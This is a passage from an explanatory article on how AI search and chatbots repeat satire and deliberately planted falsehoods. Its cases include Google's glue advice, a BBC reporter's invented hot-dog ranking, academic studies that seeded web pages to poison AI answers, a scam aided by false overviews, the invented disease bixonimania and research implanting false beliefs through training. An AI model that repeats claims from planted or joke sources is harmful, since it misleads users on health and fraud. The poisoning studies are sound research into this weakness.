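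The thread's title, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", probably helped because it was very close to the search. A system that rated the thread as a whole would have rated it highly relevant, which could have helped any comment in it. 404 Media connected the answer to Google's deal to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its content. The deal gave Google a reason to value Reddit, but nothing published shows that it affected this answer.

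The type of question may matter more. A bridge has only one opening date, so a page that gives it as 1832 contradicts a page that gives it as 1934. But advice to use less sauce or drier cheese on a pizza doesn't contradict advice to add glue, so an overview can list all three. Recipe writers don't warn against glue, just as geologists don't warn against eating rocks, so there was plenty of reliable content on the topic but very little about this particular claim.

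If this is right, a system that only looks for contradictions would have let the glue tip through, while one that required a second source for every tip would probably have removed it. In August 2022, Google announced that its systems could do something similar for featured snippets, comparing a snippet's key words with other high-quality sources to see whether they agreed. It hasn't disclosed whether AI Overviews used such a check in May 2024. The check would have been less useful for the rocks answer, since The Onion and ResFrac agreed.

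### Whether the system should have declined to answer

Some critics thought Google's explanation made the product look worse. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* called the reasoning "almost circular", because Google had promoted AI Overviews as a way to answer unusual questions, such as a request for a week of cheap microwave meals for a student in a dorm, and was now blaming an error on an unusual question. This is a good reply to the point that hardly anyone had asked about rocks, but a weaker one to the point about scarce content, because the web has thousands of microwave recipes that a model can combine into a plan. The blog also quoted Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who thought the basic flaw was the assumption that Google's top-ranked pages are accurate.

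If Google could recognise a data void, the safest response would have been to say that it had found no reliable source. It could also have shown the links without an overview. Google had worked on recognising voids for years. In the 2022 announcement, it introduced a notice for searches where it had little confidence in the overall quality of the results. It also said it had trained its systems to detect false premises, as in "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", and now showed 40% fewer featured snippets for such questions.

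The notice was rare and erratic. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million searches that people had recommended on social media, and repeated them twice over the following year. In October 2023, only 301 of the searches, or 0.021%, produced the low-quality notice. When the researchers later repeated those 301 searches every few hours, an average of 3.2% of the searches with a notice had lost it by the next round. They also trained a model on Google's notices to find similar pages of results, and it identified 29 to 58 times as many data voids as Google had marked. These searches are not typical, since conspiracy theorists often urge their followers to search for particular phrases. Even so, if Google had used its detector to decide when to show an overview, it would have missed many voids.

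By September 2024 the notice had disappeared, although the quality of the results had hardly changed. Google told the newsletter Platformer that it had turned the notice off because it appeared very rarely after ranking improved and was often a false alarm. In the same article, *Google gives up on data voids*, boyd said that data voids have too little meaningful content to return "without scraping the bottom of the barrel".

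False alarms matter because every unnecessary abstention withholds a useful answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off in the choice of sources. A service that uses only vetted pages has reliable sources but can't cover every question, while one that searches the open web finds something for almost any question, but the quality of what it finds is uneven.

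Researchers have also tried to make models abstain when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to answer, but satire can count as enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study with several co-authors at Google, defines a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. "Plausible" means only that the answer is the right sort of thing, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The definition deliberately allows the answer to be wrong, because a working system has no answer key to check against. ResFrac's page gives a number of rocks per day, so it would count as sufficient.

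*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested a situation much like the rocks search. The researchers changed the correct answer in one passage to a plausible false one, then mixed that passage with four that contained no answer. Small language models instructed to abstain when the text was misleading did not do so reliably. To abstain on the rocks question, a system would still have to notice that the only direct answer it found was a joke.

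### What Google changed

Google's first response was to remove overviews for individual searches by hand, The Journal reported. Reid then announced more than a dozen technical changes in her post. Google had improved its detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview, and limited the use of satire and humour. It had also limited user-written content where it might offer misleading advice, and added restrictions for types of queries where overviews had not been helpful. She wrote that the company doesn't simply fix queries one by one.

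The post also said that Google had found violations of its content policies in fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene and similar content. It isn't an error rate, because an overview can be wrong without breaking a content policy.

Within two weeks, the overview was recommending glue again. A software developer, Colin McMillen, got the recommendation when he searched for "how much glue to add to pizza", and The Verge got the same result, according to 9to5Google. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that the overview now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The article was serious journalism, but the overview treated the advice it reported as a recommendation. Unlike the original pizza search, this one was a data void, because only people writing about the mistake had discussed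 how much glue to use. Golebiewski and boyd had described a similar effect in 2018, in which news headlines that denied the Antifa rumour helped to spread it. Google soon stopped showing an overview for the search.

Google also seemed to be showing fewer overviews overall. Roytburg cited research by BrightEdge, a marketing company, which found that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying that BrightEdge's queries were not representative and that its data included people who had opted out of the feature.

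In July 2025, more than a year later, Google still wasn't showing overviews for the searches that had produced the embarrassing answers, according to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a study of whether models can recognise untrustworthy sources. The block might have been left over from the manual removals or might have come from the new detection of nonsensical queries. Either way, it prevented the answers without showing that the system could now recognise the jokes. The overview about Cwmbran's roundabouts had appeared that April, after the limits on satire were in place. A question about a town's roundabouts isn't nonsensical, and the story came from a local news site, so neither the query detection nor the limits on satire would necessarily have caught it.

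The limits on user-written content were evidently partial too. Popular Science's *Study*, a 2026 article on wrong answers in AI Overviews, attributed part of the problem to Facebook and Reddit posts.

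## The hot-dog champion and other pages planted as tests

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, deliberately filled a data void. Lily Ray, an expert in search optimisation, had told him that companies were changing what AI systems said about them just by publishing articles on their own websites. To find out whether it was that easy, he published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission.

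Germain wrote that he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this topic, so a single page could easily dominate the results. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact, Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview. According to Gizmodo, both the Gemini app and AI Overviews copied his page's text almost word for word. Claude did not repeat the claim, which Gizmodo thought was because it was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page.

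Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. Pierre-Louis searched for them during the interview and got an AI Overview based on Germain's website. It described a sergeant in Portland who used hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents, and an officer in Miami who kept three hoops spinning at once. Germain had made up both officers. These were source errors, like the answer about eating rocks, but Germain had wanted AI systems to repeat his claims.

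### How the answers changed

When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the overview no longer mentioned Germain. The answer was that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After further questions, the overview referred to a "misinformation case" and a "recent study" in which fabricated blog posts had fooled AI systems. Even this corrected answer was inaccurate, because Germain's test was a journalist's experiment rather than a study. It also didn't name him or give readers a link to his page or his BBC article.

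ChatGPT first gave Gizmodo a list of hypothetical champions, led by the journalist Kara Swisher, because it had no data. It gave a good answer only when asked for real information. It then named Germain, explained that the story came mainly from one misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page and to later posts about the experiment.

Gizmodo inferred that the companies had intervened. They may have, but the answers could also have changed without that. Once the BBC and others had written about the test, the topic was no longer a data void, and some of the new pages said the contest was invented.

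Coverage of a hoax can also strengthen it. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris. But the system she asked, which Germain remembered only as either Google's or ChatGPT, still named him as champion. He told Pierre-Louis that the main reason was probably his BBC article, along with a few blog posts. The BBC article had repeated the claim while saying that it was false. Similarly, in 2024 an overview took its glue advice from a news report about the original mistake. But Germain was guessing about the cause, and the system may not have indexed Notopoulos's article.

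When Pierre-Louis searched for the hula-hooping officers after Notopoulos's attempt, Google's overview still included them. If Google had corrected the hot-dog answer by then, the correction didn't cover another made-up page by the same author.

### Fifty-six invented topics

Failed pranks usually don't make the news, so tests by journalists can't show how often a planted page gets into an answer. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, measured this in a study from October 2026. They invented 90 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, then dropped those that might harm someone who came across them and those on topics that already had plenty of reliable material. They published one web page about each of the remaining 56.

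One page was about the Singapore Airshow, a real event. It claimed that small aircraft are painted red because red is easier to see in humid haze, and credited this to a study by a fictitious Professor Benji Nato. In the test question, an imaginary visitor to the show asked why so many small aircraft were red.

Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro, a search model from Perplexity, questions about each topic. They worded each of the 56 questions in three tones, which gave 504 answers across the three models. The answers used or linked to the planted page in 156 cases (31%). Of these, 144 repeated material from the page and linked to it, five repeated material without a link, and seven linked to the page without using its material.

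Fifteen of the pages were much harder for search engines to find than the rest, and none of them appeared in an answer. For the other 41 topics, the planted page appeared in 42.3% of answers. Over all 56 topics, it appeared in 33% of Gemini's answers and 30% of answers from each of the other two products. The difference was not statistically reliable.

ChatGPT repeated Germain's hot-dog page, but it ignored the planted page in about 70% of its answers in Guerra and colleagues' study. Claude didn't repeat Germain's page, but one such result is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the joke. Guerra and colleagues didn't test Claude, so their study can't show whether it recognised the joke.

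The subject of the question mattered more. False claims attached to a recent event got into answers most often, and invented conspiracies least often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a loaded question, such as why governments are using 5G towers to move people to the countryside, may make the models more cautious, though they can't confirm this from their data. After they accounted for everything they had varied, nearly 37% of the remaining variation came from differences between individual topics, and they couldn't identify why some false claims were more likely to get through.

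### What a sceptical question changes

The three tones were neutral, excited and sceptical. An excited question might begin by saying that the idea sounded intriguing, while a sceptical one might ask whether it was plausible. The researchers also checked whether each answer that used the planted material included a warning, such as a remark that the claim was unverified or that the source was not official. ChatGPT sorted the answers and one of the researchers checked the results. Adding up the counts for the three products gives these totals:

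| Tone of question | Planted page appeared | Answers using its content that had a warning | Answers using its content without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 of 168 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) | 41 of 168 (24%) |
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 42 of 168 (25%) |
| Sceptical | 47 of 168 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |

A sceptical tone did little to keep the planted page out. The differences in the first column of figures are small enough to be chance, but the study was so small that it could rule out only large effects, such as a halving of the odds.

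Scepticism had a clearer effect on warnings. Over all three tones, only 26.8% of the answers that used planted material included a warning. Sceptical questions raised the share to 41%, and for ChatGPT to 7 answers out of 13. Gemini gave a warning in only 1 of 18 answers to neutral questions. The last column, which combines the two effects, is probably the most useful to a reader. With sceptical questions, the share of answers that repeated the false claim without a warning fell from 25% to 15%.

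People who have already heard a rumour may also repeat its wording when they ask about it. When Guerra and colleagues added two phrases from each planted page to the neutral question, the share of answers that included the page rose from 31% to 39%. Asking the system to look for newer discussions had a smaller effect, and none on ChatGPT. They advise keeping such questions short and sceptical, but say this offers only limited protection.

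### An invented concept on ten platforms

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a similar experiment on more products. They tested ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI search and six Chinese services, including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen. In April 2026, they invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and published nine posts about it, each on a different public website. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited at least one of the posts. DeepSeek and Qwen had not.

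The 31% and the eight out of ten are not directly comparable, because Guerra and colleagues counted answers and Liu and colleagues counted platforms. Liu's team asked questions every day for a week and counted a platform if it cited a post even once. They also had nine posts in circulation instead of one page.

Their counts of individual answers are closer to the other study's. After a platform first cited a post, an average of 63% of its later answers also cited one, and 32% included an invented phrase or number that the researchers had put in the posts as a marker. The platforms differed greatly. Doubao repeated markers in 66% of these answers, while Perplexity linked to the posts in 37% but never repeated a marker.

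One invented concept could have been unusually easy to spread, so the researchers repeated the test with ten more. The new topics included products, places, food, entertainment and abstract ideas. Each had only three posts, and the researchers collected 210 answers per topic over a week. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or repeated detail. The number of platforms that cited a topic ranged from none to eight:

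| Platforms citing the topic (out of 10) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On average, about half the platforms cited an invented topic, and 32% of all 2,100 answers did. Nine of the ten topics succeeded, but with so small a sample, the true rate for topics like these could be anywhere from 60% to 98%, by the researchers' calculation. They don't explain why one topic failed on every platform. As in the Abu Dhabi study, much seems to depend on the individual topic.

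Deleting a false post also may not remove its claim from AI answers. Liu and colleagues deleted the posts from their first experiment after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept when the measurements ended on day 15. Stored copies are a likely reason.

Some companies sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to promote an invented research topic, and Doubao repeated details of it about an hour after the posts went up. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

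### Why one page can be enough

Guerra and colleagues describe a parent who asks an AI assistant whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The supplement is a hoax, and the only pages that mention it come from the person selling it. As with the advice to eat rocks, experts have published nothing that contradicts the claim.

The link below the answer can then make the parent more confident, because the answer and the linked page seem to be two sources that agree. But the system has only reworded the page, so both rest on one person's claim.

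A careful person could still learn something from the lack of other sources. If several well-known journalists really had competed in South Dakota, other people would almost certainly have mentioned it, so the chance of finding no second page might be 5%. If the contest was invented, that chance might be 90%. Someone who began with even odds should therefore consider the contest 18 times as likely to be invented as real (0.90 ÷ 0.05), which leaves a probability of about 5% that it took place.

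The same reasoning gives a different result for an obscure event. If a village really held a small hot-dog contest, the chance of finding no second page about it might be 80%. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that the contest took place is 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.90), or about 47%, barely below the initial 50%. A system that rejected every claim with a single source would lose a great deal of true information about small places and events, so it has to estimate who else would have written about the claim if it were true.

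### Topics that other people write about

Both studies mostly used invented topics because that made the results easy to interpret. If nobody else has ever mentioned Professor Nato, an answer that names him must be drawing on the planted page. But the use of invented topics also makes the studies a poor guide to how often AI search is wrong in ordinary use. The Abu Dhabi questions also assumed that the user had already heard the false claim and was asking about it, so the 31% applies only to people in that situation.

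Guerra and colleagues didn't test well-covered topics, partly because planting false claims about subjects such as vaccines would raise ethical problems. Liu and colleagues did test a widely discussed opinion topic, and only three of the ten platforms cited their posts on it. Once a platform had cited one, 19% of its answers cited a post and 3.5% repeated an invented detail, compared with 63% and 32% for the invented concept. The platforms seem to have mostly used existing pages instead of the planted ones.

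Their third topic, a product that didn't exist, complicates this explanation. No other pages discussed it, yet only three platforms cited the posts and under 5% of the later answers repeated a detail from them. This is probably because the researchers asked shopping questions, which many pages about real products can answer. Whether AI search repeats made-up content may depend on whether other pages can answer the question, even if none of them mentions the invented thing. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't isolate a single cause because the three topics differed in several ways.

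Germain also found examples of commercial manipulation, which are harder to dismiss as curiosities. Gizmodo lists an AI answer that described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects, and recommendations of hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and gold investment companies that came straight from press releases. Other pages already cover these topics. There is plenty of text about hair transplants, for example, though much of it probably comes from businesses that sell them. But these examples were chosen because they went wrong, so they don't show how often AI answers are wrong. Laboratory tests that give models conflicting sources are a better way to study such cases.

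### The man who was not a 49er

In August 2026, US prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, and an 18-year-old associate with wire fraud and conspiracy. According to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026), Love posed as a wealthy property investor or as a player for the NFL's San Francisco 49ers. He allegedly met most of his victims through dating apps and, with the associate acting as his financial adviser, persuaded them to put money into investments that didn't exist. Investigators have identified 26 victims and about $1.3 million in payments. *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Love has since been indicted on a conspiracy charge. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

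Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document stating that search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his false posts on social media. *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) reports that investigators got the same result in January 2026. The NFL and the team told the FBI that they had never employed him, according to *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026).

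Love also used the false answers in his own posts. Defector's *Daejon Love Will Go Down As A Scammer For The Ages* (2026) describes a video in which he showed two screenshots of a Google AI result that called him a wide receiver for the team. "That's Google, that's not me, that's Google," he said. If the FBI is right about where the answer came from, Google's system was repeating what Love had written about himself, and he presented the result as independent proof.

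Unlike the South Dakota contest, this claim was easy to check. Cohen reports that one of the investigators' searches, for Daejon Love's name and "49ers", returned the team's official roster between links to his social media. The roster lists every player, so the absence of Love's name shows that he isn't on the team, but no sentence on the page says so. A system that only compares statements would find several profiles that agreed and nothing that contradicted them. To catch the error, it would have to know that the roster was complete, look for Love's name and draw a conclusion from its absence. Google hasn't explained the error, so nobody outside the company knows whether its system used the roster.

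This is the most serious case here of a false AI answer being used against real people, but AI may have played only a small part. The alleged fraud began in February 2022, more than two years before Google released AI Overviews to all US users. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon describes romantic relationships, faked account balances and video calls, and doesn't mention AI. There is no public evidence that Love wrote his posts to influence AI systems, and they would have helped him impress women and followers anyway. No published account gives the number of victims who saw a false AI answer or shows that anyone sent money because of one. The women most exposed to such answers were those who already doubted him and searched his name to check.

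## The invented disease whose papers said they were made up

Bixonimania is a skin condition that doesn't exist. Blue light from screens supposedly causes it, making the eyes sore and darkening the skin around them. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team in early 2024 to see whether AI systems would take up false medical information. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in the April 2026 Nature article *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

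Osmanovic Thunström wanted an example for her lectures. She explained in a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few of her students knew where the text used to train language models comes from. Most of the students were studying medicine or psychology, so she chose a disease. Her team wrote two blog posts on Medium and then two research papers for a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review.

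The papers contained many clues that they were fake. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates to "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. His listed employer was Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists. The disease's name should have puzzled a skin specialist, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, both from Star Trek, and the funders included a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in The Simpsons.

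These labels were sentences in the body text, so they were harder to lose than a satire site's banner or a tag at the foot of a page.

### Answers that came before the papers

The order of events limits what the experiment can prove:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Blog posts about bixonimania appear on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
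| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the medical journal Cureus cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its report |

Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini wrote that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. Both gave these answers 13 days before the first preprint, so the disclaimers in the papers weren't available to them. The blog posts were the only known source at that point. The clues Osmanovic Thunström listed in her interview were all in the papers. One of the posts was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", which implies that some people do.

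The dates also suggest that the claim got into the answers through search rather than training data. Osmanovic Thunström described the experiment mainly as a test of training data. She expected her text to reach the models through Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied the web since 2007 and whose archive many developers use. But companies usually take months to train and release a model, so a post from mid-March could hardly have been in the training data of a model that people were using in mid-April. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and most likely found the posts by searching the web. Hardly anything else online contained the word "bixonimania", so a search for it was a data void, like the search for hot-dog-eating journalists.

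That April, ChatGPT was also telling users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania, according to Smithsonian magazine. AI Central's newsletter article *Bixonimania* also names Perplexity, and dates all four products' answers no more precisely than to the months after the posts.

Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease and others from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. The symptom questions matter more to patients, who would have no reason to type a name they had never heard. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she asked about symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, they went through other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, before suggesting bixonimania. By then she had more or less described the disease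 she had invented, and few pages about anything else would have matched the description so well.

Answers given after 26 April could have come from the preprints, and some probably did. Osmanovic Thunström said the systems picked up the preprints as well as the blogs, which surprised her because she had expected some kind of filter. But the blog posts were still online, so the date of an answer doesn't show that a system had used a paper with a disclaimer. To show that, an answer would have to cite one of the papers or repeat a detail that appeared only in them.

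### A citation in a medical journal

In November 2024, three dermatologists at a medical institute in Mullana, India, published a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, a real and common complaint called periorbital melanosis (POM). *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", says research on the mechanism is under way, and cites the second preprint.

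Bixonimania suited the argument of the paper that cited it. Patients in that study with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for those with mild ones, and the sentence about bixonimania directly follows a passage that attributes dark circles to long screen time. The reference list preserved some of the preprint's jokes. It names Izgubljenovic as first author and gives the full title, which ends "An RCT with an r-BS design". RCT is the standard abbreviation for a randomised controlled trial, and "r-BS" is a pun on "BS".

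It is not known how the reference got into the paper. AI Central reports that Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their references and don't read them. If that happened here, the claim went from a hoax to a chatbot to a journal. But long before chatbots existed, researchers were citing papers they had only skimmed, and a search for blue light and dark circles could have turned up the preprint directly.

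In either case, the claim now appeared without a joke or disclaimer in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, next to data from real patients. An AI system that repeated it from there would have relied on a bad source, but it wouldn't have ignored a warning. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the models treat bixonimania as more real, which is plausible, although she couldn't see how they weighed it. The citation also makes answers from 2025 and 2026 weaker evidence about disclaimers than they seem, because by then a system could learn about the disease from a page that had none.

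Cureus published the paper and retracted it 16 months later, after Nature contacted the journal. The preprint server has taken down both invented papers.

By 2026 the chatbots' answers had become uneven. Stokel-Walker reported that the question "Is bixonimania real?" could get a correct reply when the name alone did not. Someone who types only the name seems to be asking for a description, and the model can supply one from whatever it has found. The question "Is it real?" is about the evidence, so a sentence such as "This entire paper is made up" becomes the most relevant one in the document. Sceptical questions also drew more warnings in tests by Guerra and colleagues.

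Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after Nature's report. As with the hot-dog contest, the coverage could explain this without any change to the systems. The attention also led to new errors, such as a viral thread in May 2026 claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As AI Central points out, that number is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about their health each day.

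### Retrieval and training

A disclaimer inside a text can fail when a system retrieves the page to answer a question and the model uses the claim but leaves out the warning. It can also fail much earlier, when a developer trains a model on the page. The model may learn the claim then and repeat it a year later without the page in its input.

Switching off web search is a simple way to tell whether a chatbot looked up the claim or learned it in training. A model that still links bixonimania to blue light and eyelids must have learned about it in training, unless it guessed correctly. If a chatbot relies on retrieval, taking down the preprints will eventually remove the claim from its answers, unless it finds copies elsewhere. A model that has learned the claim keeps it until the developer retrains it or gives it better information when the question is asked.

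An AI search answer can go wrong because the system passes the model only part of a source, as may have happened with the Welsh roundabouts, but it can also go wrong when the model has the full text. A normal summary of a medical paper covers the condition, its cause and the results. It leaves out the acknowledgements and most of the methods, where Osmanovic Thunström put her clearest clues. A model that writes a normal summary will therefore tend to drop those clues. It would keep them only if it identified one sentence in the methods as invalidating the rest of the paper.

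### Learning a claim from text marked as false

Training might be safer in this respect if a model that learns from a false text also learns that the text is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted to know whether developers can deliberately change what a model believes, which might be useful in AI safety work, and they used false claims as a convenient test.

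They further trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on 40,000 documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Other language models wrote the documents in the style of news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other formats. The researchers did this for 24 claims. Some were outlandish, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Others were plausible, such as a report that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

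The model came to treat most of the claims as true. It used them in tasks that didn't mention them, and it usually kept affirming the more plausible ones through four turns of counterarguments from a second model.

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. In the short version, they said the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed out which parts were false, and in another, they called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's belief in the outlandish claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones.

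When the researchers showed the model a document containing these warnings and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimer and identified the content as false. They couldn't tell whether the model failed to use this ability during training, or used it and learned the false claim anyway.

The way training works suggests why a warning might do so little. As the model predicts each next word of a document, the training software adjusts it to reduce this sum:

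loss = −Σ_t log P(word_t | all earlier words)

Here t is the position of a word in the document. The actual next word adds almost nothing to the sum when the model gives it a probability close to 1, and a lot when that probability is low. So training makes the document's words more probable, whether or not its claims are true.

A 500-word document might begin with a 16-word warning and then explain that blue light causes bixonimania. Training on the other 484 words rewards the model for predicting the false text. The model could do this by learning that documents with such a warning connect bixonimania to blue light, or by learning simply that blue light causes bixonimania. Both lower the sum on this document, and nothing in the formula favours the first. The difference shows up only when someone later asks about the disease without including the warning, and a model that has learned the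 plain claim repeats it.

An outlandish claim conflicts with what the model has already learned. Its training data included thousands of textbooks with the correct law of gravity, so it can probably learn that some odd documents contain a different law more easily than it can learn that the different law is true. That would explain why the warnings helped with gravity and not with golf, though Slocum and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

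One approach that did work was to replace the documents with conversations, each of which began by telling the model that the facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. After this training, the model gave correct answers again once the instruction was removed. The researchers think it had learned the false claims as part of a role and not as facts. The same instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents, which are closer to what a developer collects from the web.

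Bixonimania is more like the golf story than the law of gravity, because it contradicts nothing a model would have learned before. Plenty of people already worry about screens and dark circles. If a developer trained a model on the preprints, the sentence "This entire paper is made up" probably did little to stop the model from learning that the disease was real.

The invented university may not have mattered much either. Osmanovic Thunström created it because she believed that AI systems rank universities highly as sources. But when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to credit famous institutions, fictional ones or none, the model learned the claims about equally well. It learned them somewhat less well when everyday language replaced technical language.

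The experiments differ greatly in scale. Llama usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while Osmanovic Thunström's team published four texts on a web of billions of pages. A model might need far fewer documents to learn a new word, which has no established meaning to displace, and other pages soon repeated this one. But Osmanovic Thunström herself had thought there were too few mentions for the models to learn it. Retrieval explains the April 2024 answers better than training does, and it remains a good explanation for many of the later ones.

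A model also seems to give up a claim more easily if it has only read it in its input. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in a model's instructions without training it on them, the model used the claims in its work but often gave them up when challenged. A user may therefore have a better chance of getting a correction when an error comes from a retrieved page than when the model learned it in training. However, the researchers wrote their instructions to be as convincing as possible and didn't test web pages.

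There is also some evidence of this difference inside the models. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a statement as false. The average reading was 0.534 for a false fact in the prompt and 0.007 for a true one. Training the model to accept facts supplied in the prompt lowered the reading for false facts to 0.013. A model needs some basis for treating a statement as false to show such a sign, and it may have none for a disease it has never come across.

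### The effect of clinical prose

Apart from the jokes, the bixonimania papers looked professional, which may have helped them pass as real. In a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues examined how language models react to false medical claims in different kinds of text. They tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces a text from The Lancet. But the announcement by the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

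*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary for health managers, describes the study's design. The researchers used three kinds of text. The first was real discharge notes, the summaries a hospital writes when a patient goes home, and two physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each. The second was 140 examples of health misinformation, selected from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third was short clinical scenarios that contained a false claim, 300 of them according to Mount Sinai. The basic prompt asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information, an instruction that AI search systems usually don't get. The test therefore measured how often a model missed a false claim when it had been told to look for one.

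The models accepted the false claim in about 32% of cases overall and in almost 47% when it was in a hospital note, according to *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, a Reuters story republished by DZRH. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports a figure of 9% for myths from Reddit. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary care.

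Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The large gap between 47% and 9% doesn't quite prove this, because the notes and the posts differed in more than style. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models may have been trained on text debunking them. The advice about milk was new, fairly mild and surrounded by genuine medical text. The short scenarios also count against Klang's conclusion, because they were clinical too, yet the models rarely accepted the false claims in them. A cleaner test would compare the same claim in a hospital note and a forum post.

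The researchers also presented each case with ten kinds of faulty argument, changing the framing but not the claim. The models accepted more false claims when the prompt appealed to authority than when the wording was neutral. Appeals to popularity reduced acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. So the models responded to signs of expertise, and they seem to have taken "everyone says so" as a reason for doubt. Other researchers have used laboratory tests to study the separate question of whether models can use such signs to choose between conflicting sources.

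People respond to the same signs. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a scholarly viewpoint that discusses the study, argues that readers judge medical prose by its language rather than its content. The dermatologists who cited the preprint and the reviewers who accepted the citation may have done this, though possibly none of them read the preprint.

Larger models accepted fewer of the false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was the least susceptible. Today's leading models are much more capable and would probably miss fewer of these errors, so the percentages are most useful for comparing kinds of text. Models that developers had adapted for medical use did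 consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, so more training on clinical text evidently hadn't made them better at spotting false claims in it.

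## Laboratory tests of whether models can tell a reliable source from a joke

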